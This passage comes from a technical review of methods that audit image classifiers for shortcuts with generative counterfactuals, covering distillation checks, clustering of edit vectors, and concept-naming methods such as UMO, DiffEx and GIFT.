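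They attribute these patterns to similarities in the decision boundary's orientation near different images. A shared direction may therefore be a common property of deep classifiers, whether or not the images share a visible feature.

Editing through a generative model makes such patterns less likely, and GCD's proxy may smooth out some of the classifier's irregularities. But Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier's score can vary erratically even among realistic images, and that a search can exploit this. Testing a direction on new photographs rules out quirks that affect only one image, but not those that affect most images, such as the ones the universal patterns exploit.

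Their remedy is a second classifier. They train a new network, starting from different random weights, to reproduce the first one's answers, a procedure called distillation. An edit that merely exploits the first network's particular weights should fail on the copy. The *non-adversarial rate* is the share of flips that also occur in the copy:

NA = (images that flip both classifiers) / (images that flip the first)

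*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) divides by the number of all edited images instead, which gives the *non-adversarial flip rate* (NAFR). It equals the ordinary flip rate multiplied by NA. If 900 of 1,000 edits flip the first classifier and 600 of those also flip the copy, the flip rate is 90%, NA is 67% and the NAFR is 60%. The NAFR can be much lower than the flip rate. DiME flipped 88.5% of one smile classifier's predictions, but only 12.4% of those flips also occurred in the copy.

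Bender and Morik seem too generous in describing the second classifier as an oracle that checks whether the content of the image has really changed. The second classifier learned from the first one's answers, so if the first uses gender to predict blond hair, the second probably does too, and adding a beard will flip both. A high NAFR is good evidence that the flips don't come from a quirk of one set of weights, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended feature.

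A high NA does not rule out adversarial effects entirely. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied a pattern computed for one network to five others with different architectures, it still flipped between 39.2% and 74.0% of the labels. An NA of 60% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often a deliberately adversarial pattern would carry over to the same copy.

The copy and an oracle trained on balanced data answer different questions, so it helps to use both. For images that flip the classifier under audit, the combinations suggest the following:

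| Distilled copy | Oracle | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't flip | Doesn't flip | A quirk of the original classifier's weights |
| Flips | Doesn't flip | A shortcut |
| Flips | Flips | A change in the intended feature |
| Doesn't flip | Flips | Unclear; the copy may be a poor one |

### What the decoder and the generator add

Encoding a photograph and decoding it again changes it slightly, even at α = 0. Bender and Morik suspect that DDIM inversion loses detail and makes images too smooth. If this change alone flips a prediction, the flip is wrongly attributed to the direction. The auditor should classify the unedited reconstruction and set aside any photograph whose prediction has already changed. For GCD this should take almost no extra computation, because its search presumably decodes the image at α = 0 anyway.

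This check matters most when the generator doesn't suit the images. Sobieski and Biecek used an autoencoder trained on faces in their ImageNet tests, but they give no separate flip rate for the reconstructions, so it is unclear how much the directions contributed to the flips.

The generator can also introduce correlations that have nothing to do with the classifier, as with the beard direction that turned a woman into a man. Suppose a blond-hair classifier uses only hair colour, but the direction that darkens the hair also makes the face more masculine. The auditor would then suspect a gender shortcut that doesn't exist.

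Reconstructions at α = 0 can't reveal the unwanted change, because it appears only when the code moves. Repeating the audit with a generator trained on different photographs would help, provided those photographs don't have the same correlation. An auditor can test for some shortcuts without a generator. Bender and colleagues pasted a copyright tag into the corner of CelebA photographs to plant a shortcut for a smile classifier. To test for this shortcut, an auditor can paste the tag into new photographs and see whether the predictions change. This method works for objects with a fixed appearance, such as tags and hospital markers, but not for gender or age.

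### A test protocol

These checks fit into one procedure. The auditor finds the direction with one set of photographs and fixes its sign and the largest allowed step. Testing then uses photographs that played no part in the search:

1. Decode each photograph at α = 0. Set it aside if either the classifier or its distilled copy now assigns it to the target class.
2. Edit the rest and measure the flip rate. Do the same with 100 random directions.
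3. Count how many of the flips also occur in the copy.
4. Ask people who don't know the purpose of the test whether the label still applies.
5. Measure which other attributes have changed.
6. Repeat with directions found from other source images, and with edits in the reverse direction.

A flip rate is also less precise when it is measured on fewer images. A rate of 95% has a margin of error of about four percentage points with 128 images, the number used in some of Sobieski and Biecek's tests, and about 1.4 points with 1,000.

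The following numbers are invented. An auditor tests two directions on photographs of blond women. Direction A makes the face look masculine, and direction B darkens the hair. After step 1, 1,000 photographs remain.

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction flips | 950 | 960 |
| Average for random directions | 50 | 50 |
| Distilled copy flips as well | 850 | 870 |
| Of those, people still see blond hair | 800 | 40 |
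| Of those, only the apparent gender changed | 650 | 0 |

The two directions have almost the same flip rates, 95% and 96%, both far above the random baseline. Their NAFRs on the second classifier are also close, at 85% and 87%. The difference appears only when people look at the hair. Direction B nearly always changes the hair colour, so a good classifier should change its answer. With direction A, both classifiers changed their answer on 650 photographs in which the hair stayed blond and only the apparent gender changed.

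This supports a gender shortcut for 65% of the photographs, but that figure is not an estimate of how many images the shortcut affects. Of the other 350 photographs, 50 didn't flip, and the rest flipped in ways that are harder to interpret. Gender may have mattered in some of them as well.

A low flip rate doesn't show that the classifier has no shortcuts, either. Suppose that looking masculine lowers the "blond" score by 0.4 and that most blond women have a score of about 1. The edit would flip few of their predictions, but it could still change the prediction for people with darker blond hair. Directions in z_sem also can't reveal a shortcut that only the noise code contains.

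### What a shared direction is good for

A direction doesn't have to prove a shortcut to be useful. Without one, an auditor who suspects nothing in particular would have to label the photographs for every attribute that might matter. A shared direction gives the auditor a place to start, and finding it takes little work once a generator exists. If the edited faces suggest gender, for example, the auditor has to label only that attribute, and loses a few hours of work if the suspicion is wrong.

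The direction also helps an auditor choose which real photographs to examine. If the edits suggest gender, the auditor can compare the classifier's accuracy on blond men and blond women, as Sagawa and colleagues did, without using a generator. But the men's hair may be shorter or darker than the women's, which could explain a gap in accuracy. Edits can keep the hair the same, but their results depend on the generator. If the classifier makes more errors on blond men in real photographs and also changes its answer when an edit alters only a person's apparent gender, neither the generator nor the hair can easily explain both results.

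## 2019-2025: Grouping many separate counterfactuals

A search for one shared direction favours edits that work on nearly every image, so it can miss a shortcut that affects only some of them. Suppose a blond-hair classifier relies on gender for half the women and on the background for the rest. Changing only gender or only the background won't flip the prediction for most of the dataset, and a direction that does will probably change both. The alternative is to explain each image separately and then look for changes that recur. This automates the count that an auditor would otherwise make by hand from many pairs of pictures.

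### Clustering heatmaps

Grouping explanations of individual images is older than diffusion-based counterfactuals. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) grouped heatmaps with a method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the classifier's output to score each pixel's contribution to the decision. SpRAy clusters the heatmaps, so images on which the classifier used similar evidence should end up together. A person then needs to look at only a few images per cluster.

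SpRAy is best known for revealing that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Such a tag is easy to detect because it produces a bright spot in the same place on every heatmap. Delzer and Bender later used SpRAy to group images by shortcut, and found that it worked poorly with complex features and with groups of very unequal size.

A heatmap also shows only where the evidence is, not what it is. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) gives the example of two face classifiers, one for pointy noses and one for big noses. Three kinds of heatmap highlighted the nose for both but didn't show that the classifiers respond to opposite changes. For a blond-hair classifier, a bright patch on the cheeks could mean make-up, skin tone or face shape.

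### Clustering edits

A counterfactual shows what changed as well as where. To compare the changes across images, an auditor can work with edit vectors, each of which is the latent code of a counterfactual minus that of its original:

v = z_cf − z

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Make a counterfactual for each image and compute its edit vector.
2. Divide each edit vector by its own length, so that only its direction matters.
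3. Cluster the vectors by cosine similarity.
4. Look at the image pairs nearest the centre of each cluster and describe what changed.
5. Average the vectors in each cluster, rescale the mean to length 1, and add it to the latent codes of new images, with the same checks as for any other shared direction.

Here is a made-up example with six blond women and a latent code of two numbers. The first number darkens the hair and the second makes the face more masculine.

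| Woman | Edit vector | Rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| B | (4, 1) | (0.97, 0.24) |
| C | (2, −0.5) | (0.97, −0.24) |
| D | (0, 1) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| E | (0.5, 2) | (0.24, 0.97) |
| F | (−0.25, 1) | (−0.24, 0.97) |

Any two vectors among A, B and C have a cosine of at least 0.88, and so do any two among D, E and F. No cosine between a vector in the first set and one in the second exceeds 0.47. Clustering therefore finds two groups, with mean directions (1, 0) for darker hair and (0, 1) for a more masculine face. Darker hair is what the label means, and the more masculine face is a likely shortcut.

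The mean of all six rescaled vectors points along (0.71, 0.71), which darkens the hair and makes the face more masculine by equal amounts. None of the six counterfactuals does this. An auditor who used this mean would have an entangled direction and could not tell that one of the two changes was harmless.

Rescaling prevents strong edits from dominating. Before rescaling, C is exactly as far from B, which is in its own group, as from D, which is in the other group. But rescaling also gives a tiny edit the same weight as a large one. A photograph already close to the decision boundary needs only a small edit, so its edit vector may consist mostly of encoding errors.

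The auditor also has to decide whether to group opposite edits together. If the auditor adds six women whose hair was originally dark and whose counterfactuals exactly reverse these edits, the mean of all twelve vectors is zero. Clustering by cosine would put "darker" and "lighter" in separate groups, while clustering by the absolute value of the cosine would merge them. Merging shortens the summary but hides any asymmetry, such as a classifier that responds when a beard appears but not when one disappears. Grouping the edits by target class first avoids most of the problem.

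### Counterfactual trajectories

Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Counterfactual Trajectories with Latent Diffusion Models for Concept Discovery*, used a three-stage system called CDCT to look for recurring changes without clustering. They studied a ResNet50 that sorts close-up photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses, using 29,468 images from the public ISIC challenges.

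The first stage makes the counterfactuals with a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images of lesions. It adds ten steps' worth of noise to a photograph's latent code and then removes it step by step. At each step, CDCT estimates the clean image, saves it, and runs the classifier on it, then uses the classifier's gradient to push the code towards the target diagnosis. The ten saved images and the final counterfactual form a trajectory that shows the lesion changing gradually from one diagnosis to another. With seven target diagnoses for each of 23,868 training photographs, the collection came to 1,861,704 images, including the originals.

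The second stage trains a variational autoencoder on this collection. Its loss rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes the latent codes towards a standard normal distribution, which encourages different coordinates to encode different features. Varshney and colleagues expected some coordinates to capture what changes along the trajectories. However, the collection also contains the ordinary differences between thousands of lesions, so a coordinate may have nothing to do with the classifier.

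The third stage uses a search adapted from AttFind to find the coordinates that affect the classifier's prediction. The search sets one coordinate at a time to each whole number from −3 to 3, decodes the image, and records how much the probability of the target diagnosis differs from that of the unedited reconstruction. It then ranks the coordinates by their average effect. AttFind discards coordinates with inconsistent effects, but CDCT keeps them because a feature may not change steadily along a straight line.

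| Change made by one coordinate | Diagnosis it favours | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion and surrounding skin | Melanoma | 83.9% |
| Redder lesion and surrounding skin | Nevus (a mole) | 83.7% |
| Whiter lesion and surrounding skin | Basal cell carcinoma | 80.3% |
| Darker lesion, brighter skin | Melanoma | 80.0% |
| Dark corners in the photograph | Melanoma | 73.0% |
| White patch in the centre of the lesion | Dermatofibroma | 65.2% |

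The success rate is the share of test images for which the target probability rose by any amount. A rise from 1% to 2% counts, so these figures are not comparable with flip rates. A coordinate that raised and lowered the probability equally often would score 50%.

The dark corners are the clearest shortcut, since they belong to the photograph rather than the patient. Other researchers had already identified them as a bias in ISIC, and the opposite edit favoured nevus. The redness is another candidate. Varshney and colleagues measured the dataset's colours and found that the skin around nevi had an average red value of 208, the highest of any diagnosis, compared with 188 around melanomas. The white patch, however, is a documented sign of dermatofibroma. For melanoma alone, the search separated a camera artefact from changes in the lesion, which a single direction might well have blended.

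One coordinate ranked high for every diagnosis but changed the images in ways that nobody could interpret. Varshney and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which they had tuned for sharp reconstructions even though this made it worse at separating features. Ranking coordinates by their effect on the classifier also favours entangled ones, which change several features at once. Li and Xu's search favoured them too.

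### Testing the clusters

Searching one coordinate at a time cannot find a feature that the latent code spreads over several coordinates. To find such features, Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) clustered edit vectors instead, in *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*. They used the same lesion classifier and kind of counterfactual but kept only the last image of each trajectory. They clustered the edits towards each diagnosis separately and tested each cluster's mean direction on unseen images.

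The six directions examined most closely had success rates between 70.5% and 85.4%. Several resembled known signs of disease, such as blue-grey dots for basal cell carcinoma. The results depended heavily on step size. The direction for squamous cell carcinoma, which adds white structures and irregular vessels, succeeded on 51.5% of images at a step of 60 and 70.5% at a step of 80, but the images at 80 were less realistic.

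Varshney and colleagues compared the 512-number code from CDCT's autoencoder with Stable Diffusion's own code. The CDCT code blurred fine details and gave lower success rates for most diagnoses, while Stable Diffusion's code reproduced the lesions better. Stable Diffusion's code has 4,096 numbers, four for each position in a 32 by 32 grid. A dark patch in the upper left of one lesion and a similar patch in the lower right of another therefore change different numbers, and their edit vectors may have a cosine near zero. This is less of a problem when photographs have the lesion in the middle, but for most subjects a code without a grid, like z_sem, seems a better choice. Varshney and colleagues suggest trying a diffusion autoencoder but haven't done so.

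They chose the number of clusters, K, with the silhouette score. For each vector, this compares a, the average distance to the others in its cluster, with b, the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With distance defined as one minus the cosine, woman A in the example above has a = 0.03 and b = 1.00, so her silhouette is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. The score for a given K is the average silhouette over all the vectors. It is defined only for two or more clusters, so choosing K this way can never give K = 1.

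That may have mattered for melanoma, where the best score was at K = 8. The eight mean directions had an average cosine of 0.68 with one another, whereas random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about zero. Their average cosine with their overall mean is therefore about 0.85, so they look more like variations on one edit than eight separate features. For basal cell carcinoma, the average cosine between directions was lower, at 0.39, which makes its clusters more plausible as separate features.

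The shared part may not come from the classifier. Directions in Stable Diffusion's code kept adding pink or purple tones, whatever the diagnosis. Varshney and colleagues suspect the generator, although the classifier or real signs of disease could also be responsible. They decided not to count colour changes alone as findings, and they propose tests with greyscale images to identify the cause. Subtracting the component common to all diagnoses before clustering might also help, but it could remove a shortcut that all the diagnoses share.

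Varying K, the number of clusters, from 4 to 9 changed the directions but not their overall usefulness. For melanoma, the share of images on which at least one direction had a noticeable effect rose only from 72% to 79%, and some rise is automatic when there are more directions to choose from. K is therefore a setting, and K = 8 does not mean that the classifier uses eight features.

These experiments cover the choice of latent space, the step size, K, and the use of mean directions on new images. They don't include a random-direction baseline, a comparison of ways to treat opposite signs, or a planted shortcut. No dermatologist has checked the results.

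### Passing a counterfactual to other classifiers

Clustering leaves somebody with the job of saying what each group of edits has in common. Cohen and colleagues, whose method appeared in a journal in 2025, give much of that job to other classifiers. The method, counterfactual alignment, makes a counterfactual for one classifier and measures how the others respond to it:

1. Encode an image with an autoencoder, here one called VQ-GAN, to get z.
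2. Compute the gradient of the base classifier's output f_b with respect to z, and move z against it.
3. Increase the step size until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise.
4. Give the unedited reconstruction and the counterfactual to a second classifier, f₁.

The relative change is the ratio between the two responses:

relative change = [f₁(after) − f₁(before)] / [f_b(after) − f_b(before)]

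If an edit lowers the output for "blond" from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises the output for "male" from 0.1 to 0.4, the relative change is 0.3 / (−0.6) = −0.5. A value near 1 means both outputs fall by about the same amount, 0 means the second output doesn't change, and a negative value means the second output moves in the opposite direction. Dividing by the base classifier's change makes the values comparable across images. Cohen and colleagues preferred this ratio to a correlation because a correlation can be high even if the second output barely changes.

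The relative change was averaged over 400 images per classifier for 40 facial attributes in CelebA. Removing a smile also lowered the output for high cheekbones, with a relative change of 0.90. In the reverse direction, the relative change was only 0.04, so the order of the two classifiers matters.

The more interesting pairs are those whose averages disagree with the training data. "Male" and "big nose" often go together in the labels, but their relative change was low, which suggests that the classifiers don't rely on the correlation. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are almost unrelated in the labels, yet edits that made a nose less pointy also lowered the output for smiling. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the classifier introduced this link, but it could also come from the autoencoder, if changing its latent code changes the nose and mouth together.

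Cohen and colleagues tested a planted shortcut by adding 0.3 times the output of the eyebrow classifier to the output of the original smile classifier. On their example image, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the counterfactual visibly altered the eyebrows. When they instead optimised the pixels directly, small swirls appeared on the face and the eyebrow output hardly moved, so a poor counterfactual can fail to reveal even a planted shortcut. The test was easy, however, because the same eyebrow classifier was used both to plant the shortcut and to detect it.

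A harder test used classifiers that other researchers had trained to avoid shortcuts. Some of these classify Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match the bird's habitat. Sagawa and colleagues' training method, GroupDRO, minimises the error on the worst group. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives extra weight to images that a first network misclassified, and FLAC discourages internal representations that depend on gender. Cohen and colleagues measured AUROC on images chosen so that the shortcut would mislead the classifier.

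| Task and training method | Second classifier | Relative change, ordinary → corrected | AUROC, ordinary → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | Water background | 0.35 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.92 |
| Waterbirds, JTT | Water background | 0.35 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.65 |
| Blond hair, GroupDRO | Male | −0.052 → 0.025 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Blond hair, FLAC | Male | −0.081 → −0.039 | 0.77 → 0.93 |

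In all four comparisons, the classifier with the relative change closer to zero also had the higher AUROC, as expected if the measure tracks the shortcut.

But the values for blond hair are tiny. A value of −0.052 means that an edit that lowers "blond" by 0.6 raises "male" by about 0.03 on average. An auditor who didn't already suspect gender would probably have overlooked it in a table of 40 attributes. The average could mean that nearly every edit changes gender slightly, or that 5% of the edits change it completely and the rest only darken the hair. Cohen and colleagues recommend using the averages to choose which individual images to look at. For shortcuts like this one, the spread of values may be more useful than the mean.

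The second classifier can be wrong too. Cohen and colleagues point out that a cow classifier and a chicken classifier will appear aligned if both respond to a beach. The risk was high in their own tests. The 40 face classifiers share one network and differ only in its last layer, so an edit that disturbs the shared layers can change many outputs at once. Cohen and colleagues trained the water classifier on Waterbirds photographs, where it could have learned to recognise the birds, so some of the remaining 0.25 might come from a bird classifier correctly responding to birds. Using several classifiers trained on different data, as they suggest, would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help with a shortcut for which nobody has a classifier, such as an unfamiliar marker on an X-ray.

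### What grouping gains and what it costs

Grouping can reveal several shortcuts in one classifier and show which images each one affects, but the groups are only as reliable as the individual edits. In *SCE-LITE-HQ*, Zeid and Bender (2026) warn that following a classifier's own gradients often leads to noisy searches and adversarial artefacts. Averaging removes errors that differ from image to image, but a recurring error will form its own cluster and look like a real shortcut.

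Entangled edits also make grouping harder, because their vectors don't clearly belong to any one group. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) restricts each edit to a few of the classifier's internal channels, which should make edit vectors easier to separate. But the restriction lowers the flip rate. With 20 channels, the rate on one network was 82.1%, compared with 95.6% for an otherwise similar method with no limit.

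Cluster sizes, like hand counts, are a poor guide to how often a feature matters. Zeid and Bender's method can make a second counterfactual for an image while blocking the regions that the first one changed. Clustering several counterfactuals per image would give a more complete account of how often each feature matters.

For melanoma, Varshney and colleagues needed 42 hours and 35 minutes on a GPU to make the counterfactuals and about 15 minutes on a CPU to cluster them. They report that clustering was 5.3 times faster than CDCT's coordinate search, which took 80 minutes, but this hardly changes the total because over 99% of the time goes into making the counterfactuals. CDCT's total was about an hour shorter, not counting the training of its autoencoder, because its counterfactuals took slightly less time to make.

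GCD avoids most of this work. It also doesn't need the classifier's gradients, which Varshney and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues need to make their counterfactuals. Clustering itself doesn't require gradients, so an auditor with black-box access could cluster edits made by a method such as TIME.

Rare cases remain difficult even with unlimited computing time. Varshney and colleagues found no reliable direction towards nevus, probably because the classifier already assigned most training images to that class, leaving few to edit towards it. CelebA has so few blond men that a shortcut visible only in edits of their photos would form a very small cluster, if it formed one at all.

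## 2023-2025: Giving a direction a name

Someone has to turn a direction in z_sem (a list of 512 numbers) or a cluster of edits (a set of image pairs) into a statement such as "the classifier treats glasses as a sign of age" before an auditor can report a problem. In the studies so far, people mostly did this by looking at edited images.

People are less reliable at naming a direction than the StylEx naming studies suggest. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with a classifier that decides from a dashboard photograph whether a car can turn right. The classifier had been deliberately trained to associate vehicles on the left with the answer "no". Volunteers who saw photographs along with the classifier's answers failed to find this flaw. Of those who saw counterfactuals, 65% found it, and the rest missed it even though the edited images showed the vehicles. A counterfactual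 of a street can change a dozen things at once, whereas a StylEx animation shows one coordinate changing on a cropped face.

Naming a direction in medical images also takes a specialist. An eye doctor would recognize yellow dots on a retina as hard exudates, but most people wouldn't. *Explaining in Diffusion* argues that this need for expertise makes manual naming impractical in medicine. Even a doctor's name for an edit remains a hypothesis about the classifier, because the doctor can't tell by looking whether the exudates or a slight shift in brightness changed the prediction.

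### Unsupervised Model Diagnosis: from an edit to a word

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, automated the naming. Their method, UMO, first optimises an edit against the classifier and then looks for words that match it. In its StyleGAN version, the edit is a vector Δs in StyleSpace:

1. Start with a small random Δs and sample a style vector s.
2. Generate an image x from s, and an edited image x̂ from s + Δs.
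3. Run the classifier on both images and adjust Δs by gradient descent to reduce the loss.
4. Repeat with new style vectors.

L = L_target + 10 · L_CLIP + 100 · L_SSIM + L_reg

L_target is low when the classifier's prediction for x̂ is the reverse of its prediction for x. For example, if the classifier gives x a 90% probability of being male, the target for x̂ is 10%. L_SSIM penalises changes to the picture's structure, and L_reg, the sum of the absolute values in Δs, discourages unnecessary edits.

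L_CLIP keeps the search from turning men into women. CLIP, the network that compares images with captions, also classifies both images, and the loss rises if its classification changes. Wang and colleagues tested this on a gender classifier that they had trained to rely on smiles. Without L_CLIP, the edit changed a man's gender, but with it, the edit removed his smile and kept his gender the same. Li and Xu needed labels to keep their search away from the target attribute, whereas UMO needs only the names of the classes. But CLIP has its own associations, so UMO will tend to avoid a shortcut that the classifier shares with CLIP. For example, if both rate people with glasses as older, the loss penalises adding glasses.

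UMO can optimise several vectors at once. For each image, it updates only the vector that works best on that image, so different vectors specialise in different changes. (The published pseudocode picks the vector with the highest loss, which would be the worst one, but this looks like a mistake.) UMO's approach resembles clustering edits, except that it groups them during the search. On one gender classifier, the first of four vectors changed the contrast and skin tone, another raised the exposure, a third added a smile and the last removed a smile.

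UMO also works with h-space in a pretrained diffusion model, where a small network computes the shift from the current activations. The shift can therefore vary between images and isn't strictly a single direction.

To find a name, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a long list of facial attributes. CLIP converts images and texts into vectors in the same space, so they could compare two differences:

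Δh = CLIP(edited image) − CLIP(original image)

Δt = CLIP("an image of a face, lipstick") − CLIP("an image of a face")

An attribute's score is the dot product of Δh and Δt, averaged over many image pairs. For an edit that added lipstick, "lipstick" scored 0.127, "full lips" 0.111, "lip gloss" 0.102 and "bleeding lips" 0.090. To avoid listing several similar words, UMO multiplies each score by a factor that shrinks if the word resembles one already chosen. The ranking always puts some word first, even when none of the words fits the edit.

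### How well did the names match?

Wang and colleagues deliberately biased three classifiers. They trained the gender classifier on 10,000 smiling men, 10,000 unsmiling women, and only 100 unsmiling men and 100 smiling women. They built an eyeglasses classifier biased by lipstick and an age classifier biased by bangs in the same way, then analysed 1,000 image pairs for each classifier.

"Smiling" and "lipstick" came first by a wide margin. For age, "brown hair" came first and "bangs" second. Wang and colleagues found that 85.82% of the brown-haired faces in CelebA are labelled "young", and concluded that UMO had discovered another spurious correlation. That percentage means little without the share of young faces in the whole dataset. The classifier was also trained on a specially selected sample, in which the correlation may have been different. Wang and colleagues don't report changing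 only the hair colour to see whether the prediction changed.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 would have suggested the right word. Wang and colleagues publish a selection from its list that includes "bangs", but the word is missing from what they describe as the full list.

In another test, Wang and colleagues added misleading candidates such as "lip gloss", "lip fillers" and "red hair" to the list for the lipstick edit. "Lipstick" still came first, but "lip fillers" and "red hair" made the top five. Wang and colleagues call these two valid matches, though they had introduced them as wrong answers. The test uses two image pairs, so it gives little evidence of how often CLIP gets a name wrong.

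The most useful check compared the StyleGAN and diffusion versions on a classifier for cats and dogs. Both produced the same top six attributes out of 88, including vertical pupils, pointed ears and a collar, so a quirk of one generator is unlikely to explain them. However, both versions used the same candidate attributes and the same CLIP model, so they would also share any naming error. Pupils and ears help distinguish a cat from a dog, which leaves the collar as the likely shortcut.

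### DiffEx: from a word to an edit

*Explaining in Diffusion* works in the opposite order. Its method, DiffEx, names each attribute before making an edit for it. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, receives a few sample images and a description of the task, and produces a hierarchy of attributes, such as facial hair, then beards, then particular kinds of beard. An existing editing tool, LEDITS++, makes each change with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL.

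Testing every combination would take too long, so DiffEx uses a form of beam search:

1. Apply each top-level attribute to a set of images and average the classifier's score for the chosen class.
2. Keep the B attributes with the highest averages, provided they exceed a threshold.
3. Add the more specific attributes below each of these, and keep an addition only if it raises the average further.
4. Continue down the hierarchy and return the attribute or combination with the highest score.

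Suppose an auditor runs the search with B = 2 to find what makes a classifier label faces as old. Facial hair scores 0.55 on average, glasses 0.62 and a change of background 0.41. The search keeps facial hair and glasses, and may then find that one kind of beard scores 0.66. It never tries specific backgrounds, even if a hospital corridor would have scored 0.80. This saves time, but it relies on the assumption that an important detail belongs to a category that matters on average.

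DiffEx needs only black-box access to the classifier's scores and doesn't require training a generator. *Explaining in Diffusion* applies it to faces, animals, leaves, retinas, food, buildings and clothes. Glasses lowered the score for "young", and the classifier rated faces as older with a Balbo beard than with a full beard. Some attributes, such as lip colour and eye make-up, had little effect separately but a large effect together.

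When DiffEx added a collar to an image, the pet classifier was more likely to predict "dog". UMO had already matched its edits to the word "collar" on another classifier trained on the same collection of animal photographs, AFHQ. The DiffEx finding is more convincing because DiffEx edited the collar directly. *Explaining in Diffusion* suggests that dogs wear collars more often than cats in the training images, but gives no count.

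Other names in its results explain very little. The top attributes include "disease presence" for the leaf-health classifier and "glaucoma" for the retinal-disease classifier. An edit described as "add disease" may well lower a health score, but an auditor can't tell from that description which visible feature lowered it.

The evidence on edit quality is mixed too. Fifty people rated how well the edits avoided unrelated changes, and the averages on a 1-to-5 scale were 3.16 for birds and 3.20 for faces. *Explaining in Diffusion* treats these ratings as a success, although they are close to the middle of the scale. In a second study, 35 people chose which of four attributes best explained an edited bird. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with heatmaps. But the DiffEx pictures came with the attribute's name, so the study partly measured whether people could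 copy a label. It doesn't show that the named attribute changed the classifier's score.

### GIFT: testing a name by editing the image again

GIFT starts from counterfactuals, as UMO does, but also edits the named attribute directly, as DiffEx does. It has four stages:

1. Make counterfactuals for many images, using the classifier's gradients.
2. Have a vision-language model describe how each counterfactual differs from its original.
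3. Give all the descriptions, with the classifier's answers before and after each edit, to a language model that proposes general explanations.
4. Test each proposal on other images, first by correlation and then by editing.

To measure the correlation, GIFT uses another model to check which images contain the concept. It then calculates directed information (DI), the share of the uncertainty about the concept's presence that disappears once the classifier's answer is known. This step takes little compute, but its result can be misleading. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) had pointed out that a concept can correlate with a prediction without influencing it, and proposed measuring how the prediction changes when only the concept changes.

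GIFT therefore adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from those that have it. It then computes PNS, the probability of a necessary and sufficient cause, which is the share of images that the classifier assigns to the class only when the concept is present. It also computes CaCE, which is PNS minus the share assigned to the class only when the concept is absent.

Zablocki and colleagues applied this to a classifier trained on CelebA to tell old faces from young ones:

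| Concept for "old" | PNS | CaCE | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 16.0% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 7.0% | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| Receding hairline | 5.0% | 2.0% | 29.9% |
| Neck wrinkles | 3.5% | 3.0% | 28.1% |
| Glasses, forehead wrinkles and eye wrinkles | 28.9% | 26.8% | 65.6% |
| Glasses and receding hairline | 25.4% | 24.6% | 61.4% |

A receding hairline had the strongest correlation of any single concept but hardly any effect, while glasses had the largest effect despite a weaker correlation. For 16% of faces, the classifier's answer was "old" with glasses and "young" without them, and for 4.5% it was the reverse. StylEx and DiffEx had also found that glasses shifted other classifiers' output toward "old", so the effect of glasses is one of the better-supported findings in this literature.

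Adding the two shares gives the named edit a flip rate of 20.5% for glasses and 31.0% for glasses combined with both kinds of wrinkles. GCD's unnamed direction flipped 96.0% of age predictions on similar faces. The GCD and GIFT rates aren't directly comparable, because GCD searches for the best step size and GIFT makes one edit per image. Still, the gap suggests that "glasses and wrinkles" may describe only part of what such a direction changes.

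The image editor also limits the scores. Zablocki and colleagues tested GIFT on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, where they knew the rule each classifier had learned. GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of 12 classifiers. A perfect edit of the true cause should give a PNS near 100%, but the true rules scored between 24.2% and 71.7%. "Metal object" scored lowest, perhaps because many scenes contain several metal objects and removing one leaves the others. A low PNS may therefore be due to a failed edit rather than a wrong name.

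In the one failure, the rule was "red metal object". The language model generated "red object" and "metal object" separately, with PNS values of 43.9% and 13.6%. Combining them by hand raised the PNS to 61.6%. A name that is only partly right can pass a test, so it helps to try more specific versions of names that pass.

### The left-lane bias

GIFT also found the bias planted in the driving classifier. Its three strongest explanations for "cannot turn right" were dense traffic (PNS 53%), dense traffic in the left lane (47%) and dense traffic close to the car (29%). Zablocki and colleagues consider the first and third reasonable and the second a bias. But adding dense traffic to a street usually puts vehicles in the left lane, so the planted bias could account for much of the top score. Adding traffic only on the right would separate the effect of dense traffic from that of vehicles in the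 left lane.

Tests on the same classifier show what happens when GIFT skips certain stages. GPT-4's own list of possible biases didn't include the left lane. GIFT also missed it when it described the original and the counterfactual separately instead of describing the difference between them. The useful information came from comparing an actual counterfactual with its original, which suggests that DiffEx, which lists plausible attributes, would probably have missed this flaw too.

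GIFT can also miss rare shortcuts because of its correlation filter. On faces and streets, it edited only concepts with a DI of at least 15%. Suppose 1% of photographs have a copyright tag, the classifier gives all of them a positive answer, and half of all photographs get a positive answer. The DI is only about 12%, because knowing that the answer is positive helps little in predicting whether a photograph has a tag. GIFT would discard the tag before testing it, although the tag might determine the answer whenever it appears.

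### DeX: removing a concept without drawing the image

Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid image editing altogether. Their method, DeX, explains why a classifier considers a photograph private rather than safe to share. The classifier works on vectors from OmniBind, a model that, like CLIP, places images and texts in one space. DeX subtracts words from the image's vector:

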